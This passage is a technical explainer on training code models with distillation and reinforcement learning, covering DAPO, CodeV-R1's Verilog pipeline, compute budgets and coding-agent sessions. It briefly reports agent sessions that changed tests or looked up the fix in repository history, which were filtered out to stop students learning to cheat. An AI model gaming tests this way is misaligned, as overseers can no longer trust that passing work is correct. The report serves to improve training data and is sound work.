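- p_θ is the probability that the current model gives a token, and p_old is the probability from the version that wrote the attempts. Their ratio rᵢ,ₜ shows how far training has already moved that token.
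- Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage.
- clip(r, a, b) returns r, or the nearer limit if r lies outside the range from a to b.
- ε_low and ε_high set that range. *DAPO* uses 0.2 and 0.28.
- 𝔼 is the average over problems and sampled attempts.

The clip limits how much the model changes in response to one batch of attempts. Once a token in a successful attempt has become 28 percent more probable, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. Earlier methods used 0.2 for both limits, so a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before the incentive disappeared, while one at 0.9 could rise almost to certainty. The higher upper limit gives unusual tokens more room to rise. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) justifies this for code on the grounds that a rare program that passes every test should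 have a large effect on the model.

Dividing the loss by the total number of tokens gives every token in the group the same weight. In the original GRPO, each attempt has the same weight, so a token in a long attempt counts for less and a long stretch of repetition draws only a weak penalty. All the tokens in one attempt still share one advantage, so training reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt along with the good ideas. On-policy distillation gives finer feedback because the teacher scores each token of the student's attempt.

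### Why some problems give no signal

If every attempt in a group passes, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. The same happens when every attempt fails, because a near miss gets the same reward as nonsense.

If the model solves a problem with probability q, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

$$1-q^K-(1-q)^K$$

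With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time almost always gives a mixed group, with some attempts passing and others failing. The chance of a mixed group falls to 56 percent at a 95 percent success rate, and to 15 percent at a success rate of either 99 percent or 1 percent. This is a good reason to distil first, because an untrained student may fail hard problems every time, while a distilled one that succeeds occasionally has something to learn from.

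*DAPO* handles uniform groups with dynamic sampling. The software generates attempts at extra problems, discarding any group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, until the batch is full. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that the discarded attempts still cost money. In *DAPO*'s experiment, however, the model reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

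That experiment used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam with 30 questions. Plain GRPO scored 30 percent. Several changes, including the higher clip limit and better handling of overlong answers, raised the score to 42 percent, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50 percent. Dynamic sampling produced the largest single gain, but the researchers added the changes one after another, so the size of that gain may depend on the earlier changes.

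Teams can also remove unsuitable problems before training. *VeriReason* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generated eight attempts per problem and dropped the problems whose rewards were all low, all high or nearly identical. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a run with 24,000 programming problems, about 10,000 of which the starting model solved on every attempt. Over 40 percent of the dataset therefore gave no training signal at first, and filtering it out in advance would have saved the compute used to generate those attempts.

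### CodeV-R1, from circuit code to training problems

*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results before and after reinforcement learning, and the hardware hours for each stage. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model, CodeV-R1, writes Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A Verilog module lists its input and output signals and specifies how the outputs respond to the inputs, often at each tick of a clock.

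This method is hard to apply to Verilog because few public circuit designs come with a matching description and reliable tests. Zhu and colleagues started from existing code and worked backwards to the descriptions.

1. They collected Verilog code from GitHub and had DeepSeek-V3 write a problem description for each piece, which gave about 150,000 pairs.
2. They gave DeepSeek-R1 only the descriptions. It wrote a reasoning trace and a new circuit for each one.
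3. They dropped every problem that either of two short-answer Qwen coding models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could solve in five attempts. They also removed code that a standard tool couldn't turn into a circuit and examples that resembled benchmark problems. This left about 87,000 examples.
4. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on those examples for six passes, producing the distilled model.
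5. For reinforcement learning, they kept only the problems for which DeepSeek-R1's circuit behaved like the original. They then dropped those that the distilled model solved in all five of its attempts, which left about 3,100.

Because the third step keeps problems that a model fails, it also keeps broken ones. If a description doesn't match its original circuit, a model that follows the description will fail the check. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the description asked for a 32-bit divider, but the original file held an empty module with some comments. An example like this may do little harm in fine-tuning, because DeepSeek-R1's answer can still be a sensible response to the description. Reinforcement learning, however, would penalise a correct divider for not matching the empty circuit.

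The fifth step removes most such cases. If a circuit still behaves the same after one model has described it and another has rebuilt it from the description, the description probably contains what a solver needs. Two errors could cancel out, for instance if the first model described an adder as a multiplier and the second made the opposite mistake, but that should be rare with capable models. The step also removes any sound problem that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, so the student gets no practice on problems its teacher failed to solve.

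### Testing whether two circuits match

The reward depends on a program that checks the student's circuit against the original. The program first analyses the original to find its inputs, outputs, clock and reset signals. It then feeds the same random inputs to both circuits and compares their outputs. For a circuit without a clock, it runs 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs each. For a clocked circuit, it runs one set of sequences with the reset signal used normally and another with random resets. The reward is 0 if any outputs differ or if the answer is in the wrong format.

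When Zhu and colleagues compared original circuits with themselves, the checker wrongly reported a difference in 0.3 percent of cases, compared with 7.6 percent for tests written by DeepSeek-V3. The checker was less reliable at finding faults than at avoiding false alarms. It caught 65 percent of the subtle errors that DeepSeek-V3 inserted into clocked circuits, while DeepSeek-V3's tests caught 40 percent.

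A student could therefore earn a reward for a circuit with a subtle fault. The true detection rate may be higher than 65 percent, because some of the inserted changes may not have affected the circuit's behaviour. But random inputs can easily miss a fault that appears only after one particular sequence of signals, and training would then reinforce the faulty design.

When building DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model for programming contests, Luo, Tan and colleagues found that popular problem collections contained flawed or missing tests, which gave misleading rewards and destabilised training. They kept only problems whose official solutions passed all the tests. This check catches tests that reject correct programs, but it doesn't show whether the tests would reject wrong ones.

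### What the second stage added

The scores below are pass@1, averaged over 20 attempts per problem. VerilogEval and RTLLM are collections of circuit-design problems. The starting model is the short-answer Qwen model before any of this training.

| Benchmark | Starting model (%) | Distilled (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v1, Machine | 60.2 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 81.0 |
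| VerilogEval v1, Human | 31.9 | 65.7 | 69.9 | 81.5 |
| VerilogEval v2, from a specification | 31.3 | 65.2 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| VerilogEval v2, code completion | 30.5 | 65.5 | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 32.2 | 57.4 | 72.9 | 64.8 |
| RTLLM v2 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 68.0 | 64.7 |

Distillation brought the larger gain on every benchmark, adding 16 to 35 points. Reinforcement learning then added 0.3 to 4.4 points on VerilogEval, and 15.5 and 10.8 points on the two versions of RTLLM. The final model beat its teacher on RTLLM but remained 4.5 to 11.6 points behind on VerilogEval.

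The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less secure than the gain over the distilled model. RTLLM v1.1 has only 29 designs, so 8 points is little more than two designs. DeepSeek-R1's score also depends on the test set-up. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured it at 55 percent on the same benchmark in *RTLSeek*, almost 10 points below Zhu and colleagues' figure. Zhu and colleagues trained each model once and report no error bars. They also sampled the distilled model at a temperature of 0.6 and the final one at 1.0, which may have slightly affected the comparison.

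Part of the RTLLM gain comes from greater consistency. On RTLLM v2, the distilled model solved 77.1 percent of the problems at least once in ten attempts, and the final model solved 81.7 percent. This difference of 4.6 points is less than half the gain on single attempts, so in many cases reinforcement learning made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally.

About 60 percent of the drop in errors on VerilogEval v2 was in compiler errors, which fell from 332 to 173. Failures in running circuits fell only from 1,825 to 1,725. DeepSeek-R1 had 144 compiler errors and 1,211 failures in running circuits, so its remaining advantage was mostly in designing circuits that behaved correctly.

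Problems with tables and diagrams explain much of that advantage. They make up 29.5 percent of VerilogEval v2, and the final model solved 55.4 percent of them, compared with 78.0 percent for DeepSeek-R1. If these figures refer to the version that starts from a specification, these problems account for about 6.7 of the 8.7 points between the two models, and the final model would be only about 3 points behind on the rest. RTLLM v2 has no problems of this kind. The problems used for reinforcement learning also resembled RTLLM much more closely than VerilogEval, so the two gains may depend more on how well the training problems matched each benchmark than on how difficult either benchmark is.

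DeepSeek-R1 also leads the student in some parts of RTLLM v2, scoring 57.1 percent to 51.4 on memory circuits and 83.3 percent to 80.0 on control circuits. The student led on arithmetic circuits, 83.7 percent to 76.6, and arithmetic was one of the larger categories in its reinforcement learning data. A team whose users design memory controllers should collect more problems of that kind before paying for a longer run.

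Zhu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on 14,000 problems without the equivalence filter, using DeepSeek-R1's own circuits as the reference. Rewards stayed lower than with the filter throughout training. The lower rewards are only weak evidence that the filter helps, because a wrong reference lowers the reward even when the student is right. They report no benchmark scores for this run, so the filter's effect on the final model is unknown.

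### Gains that need longer answers

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers longer, which can distort a comparison with the model it started from. Luo and colleagues made DeepCoder by training DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen student on 24,000 contest problems. Nous Research used the same problems to train Qwen3-14B, a newer model that already reasons. The table shows how each model's LiveCodeBench score changes with the token limit. The two runs used different date ranges, so their scores are not comparable.

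| Model | Token limit | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 16,000 | 50.2 | 45.6 |
| DeepCoder | 32,000 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| DeepCoder | 64,000 | 53.0 | 60.6 |
| NousCoder | 41,000 | 60.8 | 63.4 |
| NousCoder | 82,000 | 60.8 | 67.9 |

Reinforcement learning lowered DeepCoder's score by 4.6 points when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens. Agentica's model page, *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, attributes the drop to answers being cut off. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the same model scored 7.6 points higher than the one it started from.

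Nous Research reports a gain of 7.1 points, but that figure compares the trained model at the larger token limit with the untrained model. When both had a limit of 41,000 tokens, the gain was 2.6 points. The published table lists the same score for the untrained model at both limits, which suggests that Nous Research measured it only once. The untrained model might also have scored higher with the larger limit.

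Both projects left unfinished attempts out of the update, so the models received no penalty for running past the limit. This avoids penalizing sound reasoning that needed more space, but it doesn't discourage long answers. Nous Research found that wrong answers grew longer than correct ones and soon filled the available space. It tried three versions of the training objective, including *DAPO*'s, and none fixed this. With the smaller limit, the three objectives' scores differed by only 0.3 points, so a team has little reason to spend much of its budget comparing them.

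Zhu and colleagues instead penalised long answers. The penalty began at 15,360 tokens, rose steadily to a full point at 16,384 and stayed there. Answers still became longer overall. Fewer answers exceeded the limit on the reinforcement learning problems, but more did on the fine-tuning problems. The model may have learned to stay within the limit only on familiar problems.

CodeV-R1 also depends on long answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it solved 7.1 percent of the problems in RTLLM v1.1, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 29.0 percent. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more expensive to run as well as to train. A team should compare the models before and after this stage at the token limit it can afford in deployment.

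### The published bill and what it omits

Zhu and colleagues report the following hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

| Stage | Processors | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 | 78 | 624 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16 | 127 | 2,032 |
| Total | | | 2,656 |

Reinforcement learning took 77 percent of the total GPU-hours. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, fine-tuning cost about $1,250 and reinforcement learning about $4,060. On RTLLM v1.1, fine-tuning used 25 GPU-hours for each point gained and reinforcement learning used 131. On VerilogEval v2, when generating code from a specification, the figures were 18 and 564. The second stage is therefore hard to justify on cost if a team's work resembles VerilogEval more than RTLLM. Later points are usually harder to gain, however, so these figures don't show that more fine-tuning would have brought the same improvement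 for less.

Reinforcement learning would have cost more with ordinary dynamic sampling. Zhu and colleagues set the number of problems in each round according to the share of mixed groups in earlier rounds. If half the groups are mixed and a batch needs 128 of them, the software requests 256 problems in one round instead of running two. Each round lasts until its longest answer is finished, so running fewer rounds saves time. Training ran 1.25 times as fast overall and 1.44 times as fast after step 150, when the model was solving more problems on every attempt and the share of mixed groups had fallen.

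The total of 2,656 GPU-hours excludes the computation used to run the teacher. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 150,000 responses, and DeepSeek-V3 generated the same number of descriptions. The team discarded 63,000 of the responses before fine-tuning. For the difficulty filter, the two Qwen models made up to ten attempts per problem, or up to 1.5 million short answers. Testing them all would take about 28 hours at the checker's reported speed of 15 circuits per second. The total also excludes any trial runs.

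### Why the usual comparisons mislead

Zhu and colleagues cite two other runs to show how much compute reinforcement learning takes. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model took half an hour on 16 H100 processors, or 8 GPU-hours. Training DeepCoder with reinforcement learning took 2.5 weeks on 32 H100s, or about 13,440 GPU-hours, nearly 1,700 times as much.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model that gave short answers on only 1,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Training took 26 minutes and used about 7 GPU-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates would cost a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices.

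That cost covers only the last step. Muennighoff and colleagues first had one of Google's Gemini models write traces for 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. The selection mattered, because a model trained on a random 1,000 scored only 36.7 percent. If the traces averaged 5,000 tokens and cost $2 per million tokens, generating them would have cost about $590, some 40 times the $14 for 7 GPU-hours at $2 each.

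Their experiment supports using a small training set in this setting. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as the small set, and the resulting model scored 53.3 percent on AIME instead of 50.0 percent, a difference of one question. But Muennighoff and colleagues didn't test code, and He and colleagues found that training on 1,000 coding examples more than halved the scores of two smaller models. The AIME result is therefore a poor basis for budgeting a code model.

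The ratio between the two runs' totals doesn't show how much compute reinforcement learning adds, because the runs differ in too many other ways. DeepCoder trained on 24 times as many problems as *s1* and had to generate many attempts at each, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens. It also started from a model that DeepSeek had distilled on about 800,000 examples, and neither total includes the compute for that distillation. The *s1* model is more than twice as large as DeepCoder, and its tests cover mathematics and science. Neither total converts one-to-one to A100 hours, since an H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100 for this kind of arithmetic.

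The two stages of CodeV-R1 make a better comparison because they used the same model size, type of processor and subject. Reinforcement learning took 3.3 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning, though even this ratio depends on choices such as six passes of fine-tuning and 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

Newer hardware and software have lowered the cost of a run like DeepCoder's. Luo and colleagues released software that overlaps parts of the training process and, they report, doubles its speed. Nous Research trained on the same 24,000 problems for four days on 48 of Nvidia's newer B200 processors, or 4,608 GPU-hours. A B200 costs more per hour to rent than an H100, and the run may have had fewer steps, so the saving in dollars is unclear.

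### Estimating the cost of a new run

A team can estimate the teacher's bill before it generates anything:

$$\text{teacher cost} = \text{responses} \times \text{tokens per response} \times \text{price per token}$$

Zhu and colleagues don't report the average length of DeepSeek-R1's answers. DeepSeek's own code examples averaged 7,436 tokens, but circuit problems may need fewer, so 6,000 is a reasonable guess. At that length, the 150,000 responses, including discarded ones, would total 900 million tokens and cost $1,800 at an assumed $2 per million. A range of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response gives $1,200 to $2,400. The assumed price is close to the roughly $2.30 per million that DeepSeek's own dataset cost. The descriptions in the prompts averaged only 378 tokens, so processing them would add little to the cost.

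By this estimate, the teacher's responses cost more than the $1,250 of fine-tuning that used them. Including them would raise CodeV-R1's total from about $5,300 to $7,100.

For training, the usual estimate of the arithmetic is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens processed}$$

Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula ignores the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the trace. The number of tokens processed is the number of tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes.

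In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the attempts, which adds two operations per parameter per token. The multiplier is then about 8 for attempts used in training and 2 for those discarded. To convert operations into GPU-hours, a team divides by the processor's peak speed and by the share of that speed it expects to reach. The peak is about 312 trillion operations per second for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100.

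The next table checks the method against three reported runs. The numbers of tokens per example are assumptions. The reinforcement learning count is 614,400 attempts (300 steps of 128 problems, with 16 attempts per problem), excluding discarded groups.

| Run | Tokens per example | Tokens processed | GPU-hours at peak speed | GPU-hours reported | Share of peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1*, fine-tuning, 5 passes | 5,000 | 25 million | 1.3 | 7 | 19 |
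| CodeV-R1, fine-tuning | 6,400 | 3.3 billion | 125 | 624 | 20 |
| CodeV-R1, reinforcement learning | 8,000 | 4.9 billion | 245 | 2,032 | 12 |

Both fine-tuning runs reached an estimated speed of about a fifth of the hardware's peak. The close agreement is partly luck, because doubling the assumed length of the examples would double the estimates. Reinforcement learning uses the hardware less efficiently because the model generates tokens one at a time, processors sit idle while the longest answers finish, and the discarded groups take time that isn't included in this count.

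A team might, for example, train a 14-billion-parameter student on H100s, making three passes over 100,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each. It might then run reinforcement learning with 10,000-token attempts for as many steps as Zhu and colleagues did.

| Item | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's responses | 172,000 generated to keep 100,000, at $2 per million tokens | $3,400 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 billion tokens, 20 percent of peak | 350 GPU-hours, $700 |
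| Reinforcement learning | 6.1 billion tokens, 12 percent of peak | 1,600 GPU-hours, $3,200 |
| Total | $2 per GPU-hour | $7,300 |

The reinforcement learning figure is the least certain. DeepCoder has the same number of parameters and used about eight times as many GPU-hours, which would cost nearly $27,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. The estimate also covers only one successful run, so a team should budget for at least one failed run and for the pilot runs needed to choose the teacher.

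The team can defer the decision on reinforcement learning until it has a distilled model. It should first have the model make 16 attempts at each of a few hundred problems. If, for most problems, the attempts all pass or all fail, the team needs different problems before it rents more hardware. As a further check, Nous Research trained on just 64 problems that the model solved only some of the time. The reward should rise visibly on so small a set, but it did not until the developers removed a penalty that held the model close to its starting point.

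## Training coding agents on whole repair sessions

A coding agent works in turns, whereas a contest answer is a single text, a reasoning trace followed by a program. After reading a bug report, the agent writes some reasoning and a command, receives the output and decides what to do next. It often takes more than 50 such turns before it submits a fix. The whole record is a repair session, which most papers call a trajectory. To distil an agent, a team usually collects sessions from a stronger model and trains the student on them.

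### What a session contains and which parts to learn

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper by researchers at the National University of Singapore, Microsoft Research Asia and two other universities, works through a bug in moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. A function that should have listed the rules of one security group listed the rules of every group. A successful session, much abridged, went like this:

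1. The agent opened the faulty function and saw that it looked up a parameter called "Filter".
2. It searched the same file for a similar function, which turned out to read its filters through a helper.
3. It opened the helper, which handles numbered names such as "Filter.1.Name".
4. It searched the neighbouring files to check that the helper was the usual method.
5. It changed one line to call the helper, then ran checks, which passed.

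The agent wrote the reasoning, the commands and the edit, while the repository supplied the file contents, search results and test output. A student needs to read that output but doesn't need to learn to write it. Training therefore adds a mask to the usual fine-tuning loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} m_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here x is the issue and y₁, y₂, … are all the tokens of the session in order. The mask mᵢ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for everything else.

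SWE-Lego, an earlier method, uses a stricter mask that also skips turns in which the agent's command caused an error. In comparisons reported in *From Patches to Trajectories*, this added only 0.2 to 1.0 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Sessions are much longer than contest answers. In one set from the same paper, they averaged 72.5 steps and 64,000 tokens, more than eight times the length of DeepSeek's code examples. They are also expensive to run, because the model's input at each step includes the whole session so far. If each of 72 steps adds about 880 tokens, the inputs total 2.3 million tokens. With 10 percent fewer steps, that total would fall by about 19 percent.

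### The standard recipe

The usual way to build a training set is to find issues that come with tests, have a teacher attempt them and keep the sessions that pass. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give figures for each stage. They started with 3,971 Python repositories and 102,582 pairs of versions, taken just before and just after a merged change. They ran the tests on both versions and kept a pair only if the change fixed at least one failing test and broke none. This left 2,308 pairs, or 2.2 percent.

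Each version of a repository needs a working software environment. Liang and colleagues kept storage to 639 gigabytes by sharing one environment among versions from the same quarter. They estimate that a separate environment for every pair would have taken about 31 terabytes.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini then produced 8,454 sessions, 72.6 percent of which succeeded. The researchers trained on 3,693 of them, including some in which a test failed before the agent found the right fix, which gave the student examples of recovering from a mistake. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 4.0 to 30.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and a 7-billion-parameter one from 1.8 to 17.4 percent. Both teachers are closed models, so a team would have to check their terms before using them this way.

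Under this recipe, an issue the teacher can't solve adds nothing to the training set. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, two open-weight teachers attempted the issues in SWE-Gym, a collection of real Python bugs. Qwen3-Coder-480B produced no passing session for 70.2 percent of them, and GLM-5 produced none for 64.7 percent. Increasing the number of attempts per issue from one to four raised the share that Qwen3-Coder-480B solved at least once only from about 29 percent to 34.3 percent. The training set therefore leans towards easy issues, as Nvidia's did when its researchers kept only the contest programs that passed their tests.

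Some poor sessions also pass the tests. Of the sessions that passed, 7.6 to 9.3 percent reached the 100-turn limit without finishing normally. Between 6.8 and 8.6 percent of file views showed text the agent had already seen. A student model trained on these sessions also learns to take needless steps and reread text.

### Guiding the teacher with the developer's fix

Every issue in these collections comes with the patch that the developers wrote. *From Patches to Trajectories* introduces P2T, a method that uses the patch to guide the teacher indirectly. Showing the teacher the patch directly would produce sessions in which the agent jumps to the right line for no visible reason, and the student would learn to do the same.

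1. A model turns the patch into a list of facts and intermediate steps that a solver would need, typically 18 per issue. Each entry names the action that would reveal it and the entries that must come before it.
2. A critic model deletes entries that give away the answer. For the moto bug, it rejected "the fix is to call the helper" but kept the fact that a similar function uses the helper.
3. The teacher, which sees neither the patch nor the list, works on the issue in stretches of ten steps. P2T generates several versions of each stretch and, in some of them, replaces one step with a search for a missing fact. The replacement can mention only files and names that have already appeared.
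4. P2T picks the shortest version that makes enough progress, keeps the first part of it and repeats the process. It discards the finished session if the fix fails the tests.

Progress at each step is the number of new facts found divided by the number then available to find. A step scores zero if it reveals a fact whose prerequisites are missing. In the moto example, the unaided teacher looked in the wrong layer of the code and spent about 100 steps on a change that broke an existing test. P2T replaced one empty step with a search for the similar function. That version found one fact at each of three steps, when four, five and four were available, so it scored 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.70 in about 4,300 tokens. Another version also scored 0.70 but used 5,400 tokens, so P2T kept the shorter one.

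The researchers trained students on about 1,800 P2T sessions, on the test-filtered set, and on a random sample of the P2T sessions the same size as the test-filtered set. Each cell below gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved and the average cost of running the student on one issue, at Alibaba's list prices.

| Student | Teacher | Sessions that passed tests | P2T, same number of sessions | P2T, all sessions |
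|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6%, $0.92 | 42.4%, $0.85 | 50.4%, $0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | GLM-5 | 38.4%, $0.94 | 39.2%, $0.89 | 49.0%, $0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.0%, $0.92 | 37.6%, $0.87 | 43.2%, $0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | GLM-5 | 34.8%, $0.93 | 36.6%, $0.86 | 42.8%, $0.80 |

With all its sessions, P2T raised the share of issues solved by 7 to 11 percentage points and cut the cost of each attempt by about 15 percent. For the student in the first row, the cost per solved issue fell from $2.32 to $1.55.

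Most of P2T's improvement came with the extra sessions, many of them from issues that the teacher could not solve unaided, although the researchers credit better sessions rather than more of them. With the same number of sessions, P2T gained only 0.8 to 2.8 points, which is close to the noise when each student attempts 500 issues once. The cost savings are stronger evidence that the sessions were better, since about half of the savings appeared even with the smaller set.

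P2T takes about 226 GPU-hours, compared with 68 for one round of ordinary teacher attempts. The researchers therefore gave the standard recipe four rounds, or 272 GPU-hours. It reached 43.2 percent at $0.86 per issue, still 7 points behind P2T. Without the check on replacement steps, the larger student's score fell from 50.4 to 43.2 percent.

A company could use the same approach on its own code, where old bug fixes already come with patches, but it would need tests that run reliably. P2T's results so far cover only Python issues and student models from one older Qwen family.

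### Open-SWE-Traces and its two modes

Other teams have relied on scale. In *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), from the Nvidia group that built OpenCodeReasoning, released 207,489 sessions in nine programming languages, based on about 20,000 real code changes. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote the sessions with reasoning, and Qwen3.5-122B wrote those without it. Both models worked in two harnesses (software that gives an agent its tools and returns the tools' output), OpenHands and SWE-agent.

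The researchers removed sessions that ended at the turn limit, changed the tests or made malformed tool calls. They also scanned every command for attempts to look up the fix in the repository's history, because a student could learn to cheat the same way. They did not require sessions to fix the issue, and only 65,244 of them, or 31 percent, did, although the paper's text gives a pass rate of 40.6 percent.

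The main student was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. After three passes over the data, it could work in either mode. The scores below also cover SWE-bench Multilingual, with 300 issues in other languages, and SWE-bench Pro, with 731 harder ones.

| Model | Verified (%) | Multilingual (%) | Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 33.5 | 28.4 |
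| Student, thinking | 59.3 | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| Student, non-thinking | 61.7 | 57.1 | 36.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, the thinking teacher | 80.2 | | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, the non-thinking teacher | 72.0 | 68.3 | 53.6 |

The trained student's scores come from the SWE-agent harness, but the untrained student's Verified score comes from OpenHands. On OpenHands, the trained student reached 60.2 percent on Verified without thinking, a gain of about 10 points. The paper lists 80.2 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 on both Verified and Multilingual. The Multilingual figure is probably a copying error, so that cell is blank. Even in its better mode, the trained student scores 10 to 19 points below the teachers.

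Thinking made the student worse on all three benchmarks, by 2.4 to 9.5 points. The thinking-mode teacher was the stronger of the two on Verified and Pro, so a weak teacher is an unlikely cause. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that a model needs more training to learn to reason than to learn to act. Another likely reason is that the student answered without thinking before this training, so only thinking mode required it to learn a new habit. When testing the student, the researchers also penalised repeated tokens, which discourages loops, but only in non-thinking mode.

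Token counts appear to favour thinking, but they describe the teachers' sessions and not the student's.

| Harness | Mode | Turns per session | Tokens per turn | Tokens written per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | thinking | 58 | 313 | 18,200 |
| OpenHands | non-thinking | 94 | 288 | 27,100 |
| SWE-agent | thinking | 75 | 268 | 20,000 |
| SWE-agent | non-thinking | 131 | 234 | 30,600 |

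The thinking sessions used about a third fewer tokens because they took far fewer turns. But each mode had a different teacher, so the savings may come from MiniMax-M2.5 being a more efficient agent rather than from the reasoning. A team can't assume that its student will save tokens by thinking, and should count the student's tokens in both modes.

The teacher models generated a total of 6.8 billion tokens, which would cost about $13,600 at $2 per million, not counting the cost of reprocessing each session at every turn. Other teams can avoid this expense by using the public dataset.

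Several smaller comparisons help with choosing what to collect:

- Training on all sessions instead of only the successful ones raised the non-thinking score from 57.7 to 59.8 percent on Verified and from 49.6 to 57.1 percent on Multilingual. The full set is about three times as large, so the extra data may matter more than the failures themselves.
- Training on all nine languages instead of Python alone raised the non-thinking Multilingual score from 43.1 to 57.1 percent, and did no harm on Python issues.
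- Students trained in one harness lost 1 to 5 points when tested in the other. A team should collect sessions in the harness that its users will run.

### Letting the student make its own mistakes

Fine-tuning gives a student no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which matters more in a long session. If the student has a 1 percent chance per turn of making a mistake the teacher would never make, it has a 53 percent chance of making at least one in 75 turns. An early wrong edit changes the files the student reads later.

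Skills learned this way may also transfer poorly. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on teacher sessions. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7 to 30.8 percent, but its score on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 11.0 to 9.8 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student run the session. The teacher reads the same text and gives the probability that it would have written each of the student's tokens. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the difference between the two is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL:

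$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

At a given point in the session, p(v) is the student's probability for the next token v, and q(v) is the teacher's. The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent has just read a bug report and has only three possible next tokens, each of which starts a different action.

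| Next action | Student, p | Teacher, q | log(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit a file | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 |
| search the code | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| run the tests | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.69 |

The reverse KL is 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.2 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 0.69, or about 1.04. It is this high mainly because the student gives too much probability to editing before it has explored the code. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the reverse KL falls to 0.16.

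Calculating the full sum for every token takes a lot of compute, so many projects score only the token that the student wrote. They then use the score in the last column in place of the advantage in reinforcement learning. If the student chose to edit, the score of −1.95 makes that choice less likely next time, while the score of 1.25 makes searching more likely if it chose to search. Averaged over the student's choices, these scores equal minus the reverse KL, so both versions update the student in the same direction on average.

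Because of the weighting by p, a student that almost never searches will almost never receive the score that would encourage it to search. On-policy distillation therefore works best on a student that already has the basic skill, often from earlier fine-tuning. It also requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher didn't write, which a team can compute if it runs an open-weight teacher itself.

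### Why on-policy distillation can be cheap

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, argues that its method saves compute. The method can use unfinished attempts, and the teacher only scores the student's output, which is faster than generating its own. It also gives finer feedback than reinforcement learning from tests.

The company tested this on mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student that had already trained on 400,000 examples and scored 60 percent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70 percent using about 166 × 10¹⁸ operations, split almost evenly between teacher and student. The company estimates that reaching 70 percent with more fine-tuning would take about 2 million examples. Training the student on them would take 1,500 × 10¹⁸ operations, and generating them with the teacher would take another 3,400 × 10¹⁸.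 Fine-tuning would therefore need about 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the examples already exist, and about 30 times as much if the team has to generate them.

Both ratios are extrapolated from a trend line, because nobody ran the larger fine-tuning job. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures that the Qwen team measured directly. Starting from a similar model that scored 55.0 percent, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6 percent, and on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours to reach 74.4 percent.

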